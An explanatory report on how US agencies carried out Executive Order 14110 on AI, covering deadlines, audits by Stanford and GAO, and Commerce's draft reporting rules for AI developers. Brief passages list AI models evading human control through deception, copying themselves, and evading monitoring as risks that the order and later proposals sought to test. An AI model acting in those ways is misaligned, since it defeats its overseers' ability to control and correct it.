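# What US Agencies Produced Under Executive Order 14110 on Artificial Intelligence, 2023 to 2025

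## What did the order ask of federal agencies?

In Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", issued on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden directed US federal agencies to write technical standards, reports, guidance and draft regulations, to hire AI specialists, and to make it easier for foreign experts to work in the United States. He gave some fifty federal bodies about 150 tasks in total, most due within a year. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after nearly all of the deadlines had passed.

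### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the people who run federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, though presidents have issued such directives since George Washington. The main limit is that an order has legal effect only if the president already holds the power it uses, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it by statute (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service briefing). A later president can generally revoke an order by signing another.

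Most of the tasks Biden assigned needed little legal support, since telling the Secretary of Labor to write a report is ordinary management. Imposing requirements on private companies was harder. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from AI developers. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the act lets the president obtain information for studies of the industry that supports national defence. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, for new rules on cloud computing.

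The closing provisions of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made its directives to agencies subject to existing law and available funding. They also gave no one a right to sue the government over the order, so an agency that missed a deadline had to explain itself to the White House rather than to a court.

### Size and subject matter

The order had 13 sections and about 20,000 words. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. A new White House AI Council, under the deputy chief of staff for policy, coordinated the work.

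Picking the tasks out of the order was surprisingly hard. In *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents*, Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat (2024) gave three volunteers with health policy experience four hours to complete three exercises on the order. One exercise was to list every action due within six months. Everything the volunteers listed was correct, but on average they found only 73% of the actions.

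Published totals also differ. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), who kept a public line-by-line tracker, counted 150 requirements, with more than 50 federal entities in the lead (Stanford HAI, *By the Numbers*, 2023). Harris and Jaikaran refer to "more than 100 specific actions". The totals probably differ because each team counted different things as tasks. Harris and Jaikaran intended their tables for requirements with a clear product and due date, while the Stanford tracker even lists the general instruction to follow eight guiding principles.

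By Stanford's count, the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI contained about two thirds of the requirements. The largest topic was attracting and keeping AI talent in the federal government, with 21 requirements, nearly as many as the 23 on safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction combined. The Stanford researchers took the focus on talent as a sign that the government lacked the expertise to carry out the order. The Commerce Department led 24 requirements and White House offices led 25. About half of those 25 went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs agencies on management and spending.

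These totals are a rough guide at best, because one requirement might be a single meeting and another a set of rules for the whole government.

### Four technical terms

Much of the safety section depends on the term "dual-use foundation model". To meet the order's definition, an AI model must be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and work across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards for its users.

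Model weights are the numbers set during training that determine a model's outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards. Biden therefore wanted developers to report how they protected their weights, and the Commerce Department to study what happens when developers publish them.

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm, so they can find its flaws before anyone exploits them.

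A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. It is practical because a developer can estimate how much computation training will take, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists. Until Commerce set conditions of its own, the reporting duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second if they were housed in one data centre and linked by fast networking. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum. In April 2024, Harris and Jaikaran cited estimates that no model had yet exceeded the threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was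 just under it.

### Deadlines

The Stanford tracker sorts requirements into three types. A time-boxed requirement has a deadline. An open-ended requirement has none; for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to establish an advisory board on AI, but by no set date. An ongoing requirement calls for regular or continuous action, such as following the guiding principles. Some requirements combine types. For example, agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess its AI risks within 90 days and then at least once a year.

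About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, and 94% of those fell due within a year. The other 42 requirements had no deadline. In the safety section, 90% of requirements had a deadline, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy. This difference was likely to matter because the Stanford researchers had found with earlier AI orders that they could confirm that tasks had been completed considerably more often when those tasks had deadlines.

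The table gives the main deadlines, with the dates that Harris and Jaikaran calculated and some of the tasks due on each.

| Days after signature | Date | Examples of tasks due |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14 December 2023 | Labor asks the public which occupations lack qualified US workers |
| 90 | 28 January 2024 | Commerce requires reports from developers of the largest models; the National Science Foundation opens a pilot of shared AI computing for researchers |
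| 120 | 27 February 2024 | The Patent and Trademark Office publishes guidance on inventions made with AI |
| 150 | 28 March 2024 | OMB issues guidance on agencies' own use of AI |
| 180 | 27 April 2024 | Homeland Security brings AI risk management into its guidelines for critical infrastructure; Labor publishes principles for employers |
| 240 | 26 June 2024 | Commerce reports on ways to label and detect AI-generated content |
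| 270 | 26 July 2024 | The standards agency NIST issues guidelines on generative AI and red-teaming; Commerce reports on openly available model weights |
| 365 | 29 October 2024 | Justice reports on AI in the criminal justice system; Education produces a toolkit for schools |

A few tasks fell outside this calendar. The National Science Foundation had 540 days, until 22 April 2025, to establish four more AI research institutes. Other deadlines ran from the completion of an earlier task. Guidance on AI-generated content was due 180 days after Commerce's report on the subject, and OMB's instructions to agencies were due 180 days after that guidance, which put the last step in June 2025 even if every earlier deadline was met. Agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked, to finish security reviews of their data.

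For critical infrastructure, the order set out a separate sequence in which agencies would assess risks, write guidelines, and then take steps to make the guidelines mandatory. The last step was due in late December 2024, about a month before the change of president. The sequence was reasonable, since the guidelines had to be written before they could be mandated, but it meant the election result could affect the step with the most legal force.

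The order's verbs also affected what agencies had to do. Biden told the Secretary of State to "consider initiating" new rules on certain visas, so a secretary who considered the idea and dropped it would have complied.

### The ladder of instruments

The tasks called for documents of very different legal weight. A request for information, in which an agency publishes questions and collects answers, carries the least. Next is a report, which presents findings and may make recommendations but changes nobody's duties. In guidance, an agency states how it interprets the law or what it recommends. Guidance can seem more binding than it is. For example, the Department of Labor had to issue guidance that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay for all hours worked, but the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 already required this.

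An OMB memorandum binds federal agencies and can affect companies that sell to the government only indirectly, through the terms of their contracts. The main one under the order is M-24-10 of 28 March 2024, on agencies' use of AI.

An agency normally needs a final rule to bind the public at large, because a proposed rule is not binding. The agency first publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, usually for 30 to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). It must then respond to the comments in the final rule, which generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Repealing a rule requires the same procedure as making one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.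 A new president can therefore cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day but needs much longer to remove a final rule. FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* makes this contrast, based on the research service's advice at an earlier change of president.

Biden's order seldom required agencies to issue final, binding rules. On cloud computing, Commerce had only to "propose regulations", so the Stanford tracker marked the requirement as implemented on the basis of a draft. A requirement can therefore be marked as implemented without changing any company's legal duties. The Defense Production Act itself lets the government demand information, so using that power did not depend on a new rule.

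The Treasury's report on cybersecurity shows how an agency met a simple requirement. Section 4.3(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue a public report on how financial institutions could best manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. The Treasury released *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* on 27 March, and the White House listed it in a progress statement the next day. Stanford HAI then recorded the requirement as implemented, because anyone could read the document. The report gave banks advice but imposed no new obligations. Few requirements were this easy to check, since many products went privately to the president or another official.

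### Why independent agencies were only "encouraged"

The order gave no compulsory tasks to some of the regulators with the most power over AI companies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer deception, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders. Section 3(a) excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency". Congress set up these agencies to work with some independence from the White House, typically under leaders with fixed terms, and presidents had long been wary of giving them direct orders. President Bill Clinton's 1993 order on the review of regulations makes the same exception, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes.

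Biden "encouraged" the FTC to consider using its rulemaking power to protect competition in AI, and the CFPB to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias. The difference between a requirement and an encouragement is clearest in section 7.3(c), on housing discrimination, where one sentence provides that the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance and that the CFPB's director "is encouraged to" do so. Harris and Jaikaran treat such encouragements as having no deadline. The 180-day limit that opens this sentence arguably covers both officials, but the CFPB's director could still decline to issue guidance.

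### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order. The Federal Register prints it on 1 November.
- 29 January 2024: The White House publishes its first progress statement, a day after the 90-day deadline. More follow on 28 March, 29 April, 26 July and 30 October.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issues memorandum M-24-10.
- 18 June 2024: The Stanford researchers update their tracker's statuses for the last time.
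- 29 October 2024: The one-year deadline passes.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order, 448 days after Biden signed it. The revocation is one entry in Executive Order 14148, as a statutory note on Counsel Stack records. Later that month Trump orders a review of what agencies had done under it, in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January.

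## Did agencies meet their deadlines?

As far as outsiders can tell, agencies met most of their deadlines, but the White House overstated their record. On 30 October 2024, the day after the one-year deadline, it announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the order's first year, "more than one hundred in all". Outside researchers examined only the earlier tasks and confirmed most of them. The public record shows that some products were late. The clearest example is a framework for deciding which AI cloud services get security approval first, which was due in January 2024 and came out in June.

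### The White House's claim

The number is plausible, since Stanford counted about 101 requirements due within a year. The claim did not cover tasks with later deadlines or no deadline. The National Science Foundation, for example, had launched two of the four research institutes due by April 2025. This limit was easy to miss. Courtney Radsch wrote in a set of anniversary essays from Brookings that the administration reported completing all 150 requirements.

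Earlier White House statements attributed the claim of completion to the agencies. In January 2024 the White House wrote that agencies "reported" completing all the 90-day actions. It used the same verb in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), from April, and *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), from July. In October it wrote instead that agencies "have completed" the work. Neither the January nor the July statement describes any check on what agencies reported.

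### How Stanford checked it

The Stanford researchers did not accept a White House statement as proof. For each requirement they recorded what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what other public evidence showed. They then gave it one of three statuses:

- **Implemented:** public evidence, separate from the White House statement, shows that the agency finished the task.
- **In progress:** the agency has done only part of the task, the extent of its progress is ambiguous, or the task calls for continuing work.
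- **Not verifiably implemented:** the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the agency finished. The agency may still have done so in private.

In January 2024 the White House listed 29 completed actions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) matched them to 31 requirements, 21 of which were due by the 90-day deadline. It found 11 of those 21 implemented, eight in progress and two not verifiable. Of the ten with later deadlines or none, it found four implemented, five in progress and one not verifiable.

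At the 180-day mark, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House claimed were complete. The remaining 20 include tasks that agencies had partly done, so they were not necessarily failures.

Stanford's researchers reported a 90% success rate for the 90-day tasks by counting the eight in progress along with the 11 they had confirmed as complete. Without those eight, the rate is 52%. The lower figure is the better test of a claim that everything was complete, but it counts against agencies some tasks that could hardly be complete after three months, such as collecting safety information from AI developers "on an ongoing basis".

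The researchers also had to use judgement in assigning statuses, and they were not equally strict throughout. Homeland Security had to publish a guide to US visas for AI experts "in multiple relevant languages". Stanford HAI marked this as in progress because the web page had no apparent way to switch languages. But the researchers accepted a set of questions and answers for federal contractors as the Labor Department's principles for employers, even though they noted that it did not mention job displacement, one of the topics Biden had said the principles must cover "at a minimum". The department later released fuller principles, which appear in the White House's October list. In a few other entries, the status is "implemented" but the note beside it describes work still under way. A different team using the same method might have confirmed slightly more or fewer than 49.

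### After June 2024

The researchers last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024, before the July and October deadlines, and based most entries on evidence gathered by the end of May. Of the roughly 101 tasks due in the first year, 69 were due within 180 days. The researchers did not check whether agencies met the deadlines for the remaining third or so, except for a few tasks that agencies had finished early.

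For the July deadline, the White House again claimed that agencies had completed every action due, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 17. A FedScoop reporter looked for the products and found that three were not public (*Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*). One was the Commerce Department's report on open model weights. A spokesperson said the department had delivered it to the White House and would publish its findings the following week. Another was a memorandum on national security, which the White House said had gone to the president. The third was a set of guidelines for reviewing the security risks of releasing federal data, and the council responsible did not immediately respond to FedScoop's request for a copy.

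No comparable check of the tasks due in October seems to exist, so for most of them the only evidence that agencies finished on time is the White House's own statement. Some are easy to confirm individually, such as the Education Department's toolkit for schools, which the White House listed as released that month. The Brookings essays mostly assess the quality of the policies, and a January 2025 study from Stanford RegLab covers only the appointment of Chief AI Officers, agencies' compliance plans and their AI budgets.

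### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better access than Stanford because its staff could read internal documents and interview the officials responsible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in September, examined 13 requirements and rated them all fully implemented as of June.

This perfect score is less impressive given how GAO chose the 13 tasks. Each had to be due by the end of March 2024, affect AI management or hiring across the government, and have a clear deliverable. These criteria are reasonable, since an audit needs something definite to examine, but they exclude vague tasks and all those due later. GAO also drew all 13 from the order's sections on the government's own use of AI, its AI workforce and the coordination of the order itself, and none from the sections on safety, civil rights and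 workers.

Some of the 13 tasks were also very small. One was to establish the White House AI Council, which the order itself did when Biden signed it. Another required the board of a federal technology fund to "consider" giving priority to AI projects. Officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. That was enough to meet the requirement, though the fund later invited AI proposals.

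GAO also did not rate agencies on whether they met deadlines. The General Services Administration, which buys technology and other services for agencies, had 90 days to issue the framework on cloud services. It did so on 27 June 2024, 151 days late, and GAO still rated the task fully implemented. This seems to conflict with the White House's claim in January that all 90-day actions were complete. GAO wrote that the agency "finalized" the framework in June, so the White House may have counted an earlier draft.

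Changing routines at many agencies was evidently harder than issuing a memorandum from a central office. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete and inaccurate data in agencies' lists of their AI uses, and in December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out existing federal AI requirements. By August 2024, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations between them, and the other 16 had carried out none.

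### Three meanings of "on time"

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as meeting a deadline. The loosest test is whether the agency told the White House it had finished. A stricter test is whether the public could read the product by the due date. A separate question is whether the product contained everything Biden had asked for.

The table shows how ten products did on all three tests. The dates come from Stanford HAI, except for the cloud framework's date, which comes from GAO, and the open-weights report's planned release date, which comes from FedScoop. The last column is based on Stanford's and GAO's findings, except for the open-weights report, where it is based on the White House's description of the report's contents.

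| Product and lead agency | Due | Public release | Days early or late | Reported done | Published by due date | Complete in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information on occupations short of US workers (Labor) | 14 Dec 2023 | 15 Dec 2023 | 1 late | Yes | No | Yes |
| Framework on approval of AI cloud services (General Services Administration) | 28 Jan 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 151 late | Yes | No | Yes |
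| Guidance on inventions made with AI (Patent and Trademark Office) | 27 Feb 2024 | 12 Feb 2024 | 15 early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visa guide for AI experts (Homeland Security) | 27 Feb 2024 | By 28 Mar 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Report on AI and bank cybersecurity (Treasury) | 28 Mar 2024 | 27 Mar 2024 | 1 early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA (White House science office) | 27 Apr 2024 | 29 Apr 2024 | 2 late | Yes | No | Yes |
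| Guidance on AI in housing (Housing and Urban Development) | 27 Apr 2024 | 2 May 2024 | 5 late | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report on support for displaced workers (Labor) | 27 Apr 2024 | None found by 31 May 2024 | None to count | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Report on open model weights (Commerce) | 26 July 2024 | Planned for the week of 29 July 2024 | 3 to 7 late | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors (Labor) | 29 Oct 2024 | 29 Apr 2024 | 183 early | Yes | Yes | Yes |

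All ten products pass the internal test, though the only evidence for the cloud framework is the White House's blanket claim about 90-day actions. Only three were clearly public by the due date, while eight were complete in substance. Ten products are too few to estimate a rate for the whole order, but the result for these ten depends heavily on how "meeting a deadline" is defined.

Most of the delays were trivial. The 180-day deadline, 27 April 2024, fell on a Saturday, and one framework was released the following Monday. The Labor Department issued its request for information one day after the deadline of Thursday 14 December 2023, which did little harm. The Federal Register printed the request on 21 December, a week after the deadline. The more serious delay was to a framework meant to help agencies get AI tools sooner, which was 151 days late.

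It would be unfair to fault an agency for not publishing a report that Biden did not tell it to publish. He asked agencies to send him the reports on displaced workers, open weights and AI in the criminal justice system. The Justice Department could therefore meet its 29 October 2024 deadline for the criminal justice report without publishing it.

### The National Security Memorandum

The order's wording mattered most for the National Security Memorandum on AI, which sets out how the military and intelligence agencies should use the technology. The White House released it on 24 October 2024, according to Brookings. The Stanford tracker gives a due date of 26 July 2024, which would make the memorandum 90 days late.

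Section 4.8 gave two senior White House officials 270 days to oversee a process for "developing and submitting a proposed National Security Memorandum on AI to the President". The order set no deadline for Biden to sign it. On 26 July a White House spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the memorandum had gone to him, which met the order's requirement.

The literal reading is right for judging compliance, since a president may want time to revise a memorandum of this kind. But it is of little use for judging progress, because nobody outside the government could tell in July whether Biden had received a nearly finished policy or a rough draft, and the agencies had no signed memorandum to follow until October.

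### Claims without public evidence

For some completed tasks, the White House's statement was the only evidence the Stanford researchers could find. In January 2024 the White House said that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI across different kinds of transport, but the researchers found no other evidence that the group existed. The Small Business Administration had to assess whether its loan programmes and other funding covered small firms' spending on AI. The White House said the agency had "confirmed" that they did, but the researchers found no announcement from the agency itself. They also found only the White House's statement as evidence of the Labor Department's report on displaced workers.

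The health department's AI task force had until 29 October 2024 to write a strategic plan, but in April the White House listed a strategy as already developed. A month later the researchers could find no strategy, only a request for information from one division of the department. The White House may have been describing an internal draft.

Agencies had good reasons not to publish some of this work. Nine agencies assessed how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security. Publishing a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. Stanford's researchers accepted that even naming the agencies that had not finished might reveal which sectors were unprepared. They also did not expect the Commerce Department to publish what AI developers had told it about their models. Staff working to tight deadlines also had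 limited time to document their work for outsiders.

None of this explains why agencies said nothing publicly about a transport working group or small-business loans. A short notice on an agency's website would have shown whether the work was done. The researchers suggested a central page listing all government action on AI, and pointed out that the government's own site, AI.gov, had done something similar before it became mainly a recruitment page.

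### Work already under way

A product finished on time may owe little to the order. Biden told Homeland Security to "continue" its work on new rules for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. The department published a final rule in January 2024, and both the White House and Stanford counted the requirement as implemented. The rule might well have appeared at about the same time without the order.

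In a similar case, one of the 13 requirements in GAO's audit was for OMB to issue yearly instructions on how agencies should list their uses of AI. GAO's evidence included instructions from early 2023, months before the order, and a March 2024 draft update, which OMB expected to finish by the end of that year. The government's recruitment page for AI specialists also went live in October 2023. Biden signed the order on October 30, so the page was presumably built beforehand.

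However, the order's deadline probably made a difference in one case where the duty already existed. In December 2023, GAO reported that OMB had still not written guidance on agencies' use of AI that earlier directives required. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days, and OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on the 150th day.

Agencies met these deadlines with largely the same staff. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024), White House adviser Ben Buchanan said of agency workers, "We didn't take things off their plate." Some of their other work may have fallen behind as a result, but neither Stanford's tracker nor GAO's audit measured that.

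### Other AI orders

Agencies did well compared with their record on earlier AI policy. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 statute on AI in government. It found that 88% of the agencies examined had not produced a required plan identifying their powers to regulate AI, and that roughly half or more had not filed a list of their AI uses.

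That 40% and the 71% for Biden's order at 180 days have different denominators. The 40% covers all requirements, while the 71% covers only those that were due and that the White House said were complete. Implementation probably did improve, though. Biden's order had clearer tasks and named who was responsible for each, and the White House published regular progress statements, which it had not done for the earlier orders. The researchers thought outside scrutiny had also helped, since Congress had held hearings after their 2022 findings.

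Agencies have been slower with a later order, which Trump signed in December 2025 and aimed at state AI laws. It set three tasks due on 11 March 2026. The FTC was to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models, including when it overrides state law. Commerce was to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions linking broadband funding to states' AI rules. As of 24 April, 44 days after the deadline, agencies had not completed or announced any of the three, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. An FTC spokesman said the agency's statement would come "very soon". The White House had by then published a four-page proposal for federal legislation under the same order.

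Three tasks are a small sample, and they were harder than most of Biden's. An agency that declares a state law invalid or withholds a state's funding can expect a lawsuit, so its lawyers have good reason to take their time. Biden mostly asked for reports, guidance and draft rules, which agencies can finish by a fixed date without having to defend them in court.

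## What did Commerce require AI developers and cloud companies to report?

In January 2024 Commerce required a group of AI developers to answer a confidential survey, the only compulsory data collection publicly known to have taken place under the order. Commerce also drafted two permanent rules, one for AI developers and owners of large computing clusters, and one for companies that rent out computing power. Both were still drafts when Trump revoked the order, and Commerce appears never to have finished either.

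### The January 2024 survey

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave Commerce until 28 January 2024 to require reports from two groups. Developers of dual-use foundation models, including companies that only planned to develop one, had to describe their training work, how they protected model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

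Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military. The bureau sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, according to the draft rule it published that September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The survey went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau did not name the companies.

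The red-team results were probably the most sensitive item. The order tied them to testing guidance that NIST, the government's standards agency, had not yet written. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers:

- the model making it easier for non-state actors to develop or obtain biological weapons
- the model finding software flaws and ways to exploit them
- the model using software or other tools to influence real or virtual events
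- the model copying or spreading itself

A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, because the reporting duty did not itself oblige anyone to test.

Almost nothing about the companies' answers is public. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish what companies submit, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. The closest public indication is an estimate in the September draft that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the order's thresholds. The lower bound of zero is odd because the bureau had questioned the likely candidates eight months earlier. The bureau may have kept the range wide to protect the companies' answers, or it may have been unsure how to count planned models. It also wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but it cited public research by the group Epoch AI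 rather than its own survey.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed a permanent reporting system and gave the public 30 days to comment.

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. Anyone covered would have to notify the bureau if they were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring or building a computing cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months.

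Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A company that planned in March to start a large training run in September would have to report the plan by 15 April. The bureau would then send it questions, which it would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fix any incomplete answers. If the bureau wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more. The government would probably have most of its answers by June, well before training began, but the company would not need permission to go ahead.

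The follow-up questions had to cover the same subjects as the order, plus anything else the bureau wanted to know about safety, reliability or national security. Answering them could therefore be a large task, unlike filing the initial notice.

A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter, and could have stopped only after doing so for seven quarters in a row (21 months). These confirmations would have let the bureau distinguish companies that had stopped large-scale training from those that had forgotten to report.

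The wording was slightly unclear about whether companies had to report completed work. They had to file a notice about current as well as planned activities, but the instructions for its contents covered only activities planned for the following six months. A company that decided on a training run in late April and finished it by early July might have been unsure what to write in its July notice. The bureau probably meant to include such runs, since its introduction also described reports on the past quarter.

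The bureau estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly eight weeks of work for one person. The estimate may be low, since nobody could know how many questions the bureau would ask, but even several times as much work would be a minor expense for a company that could afford such a training run.

The larger risk was that the information would leak. Companies would have told one office where their biggest computing clusters were, how they guarded their model weights and which dangerous abilities their tests had found. Together, this information would be highly valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The proposal applied the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules to everything companies submitted, but the bureau had not decided how to collect and store it and asked the public for suggestions.

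### What counted as large

The bureau kept the order's main numbers but changed several of the conditions around them.

| Condition | The order, October 2023 | The proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without "sparsity" |
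| Networking within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Chipmakers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but real training seldom reaches it. Ignoring sparsity and requiring faster networking would both have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-data-centre condition would have brought in others, since developers can link several buildings into one cluster.

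The bureau also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. This is the industry's convention, but two companies could otherwise have reported figures for the same training run that differed by a factor of two. The proposal did not specify which number format to use, though chips run faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, and 50,000 would be enough.

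A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the theoretical speed, which is realistic for a large run, it would take about 29 days, and at 30% about 39 days.

Clusters below the reporting threshold could also train a model above the training threshold, given more time. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster about a sixth of the reportable size would take six months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the training run.

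The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, so about 100 H100s could reach it in the same 29 days. Many university laboratories and small biotechnology firms could afford this. The bureau did not explain why it moved these models to a separate survey, but it was probably because they would have brought in a very different set of organisations. The bureau had certified that its proposal would not significantly affect many small organisations, reasoning that only well-resourced technology companies could cross the thresholds. It is not publicly known whether the bureau ever sent the separate survey.

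### Would the threshold still work?

Using computation as the trigger drew criticism from the start. Omaar (2024) objected to it in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The government wanted to know about dangerous abilities, but computation is only an input to them, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation.

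Two years later, there is good evidence that this difficulty is serious. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer.

This is a fair comparison with the proposal, which counted later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification from Anthropic that its figure also includes the later stages. backslashN worried that the disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply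 that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more computation.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic would still have had to file notices, and it might also have had to answer questions about its smaller models, because the proposal's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes no minimum amount of computation. The training threshold mainly determined which companies had to report, and it was less clear how far it limited what they had to report on. But the proposal's introduction stated that the requirements were "intended to apply" to models that met the technical conditions, so a company could have argued that its smaller models were exempt.

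The more worrying case is a developer that keeps every training run below 10^26 operations and owns no large cluster. It would not have reported to the bureau at all, however capable its models were.

Commerce could have lowered the threshold, since the order required it to update the technical conditions as needed. But in 2024 the bureau seems to have expected to raise it. It predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as AI developed, and that updates might limit how many of them had to report.

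An alternative is to test what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Kaplan's proposal to combine tests of a model's final abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. This is closer to what the government wanted to know. A single number from training can mislead. In Kaplan's data on three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

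Test results would come too late to give the bureau the six months' notice it wanted. A sensible rule might have used a lower computation threshold for the early notice and test results for the detailed questions, though it would have covered more companies.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could secure supplies for the military. The main legal dispute over section 4.2 was whether the act also lets the government collect safety reports on commercial AI.

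The government relied on the information-gathering provision of the Defense Production Act. It allows the president to obtain reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the act, and specifically to study whether American industry can support the national defence. President Barack Obama delegated this power to Commerce in a 2012 order, and Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

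The bureau then had to connect AI models to defence production. It argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products much better. The government might need to make sure defence suppliers could get these models, the bureau said, so it had to know who was developing them. In the bureau's view, the government also needed to know about safety tests and security, because the military could not depend on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. Finally, the bureau argued that the government needed to know what the models could do so that it could prepare for enemies who might use them.

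Critics, including Republican politicians and free-market groups, thought the government was stretching the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies, to cover AI safety. They argued that almost any important technology is useful to the military, so the same reasoning could support permanent reporting by most of the technology industry. They also objected to using what they saw as an emergency power when there was no emergency.

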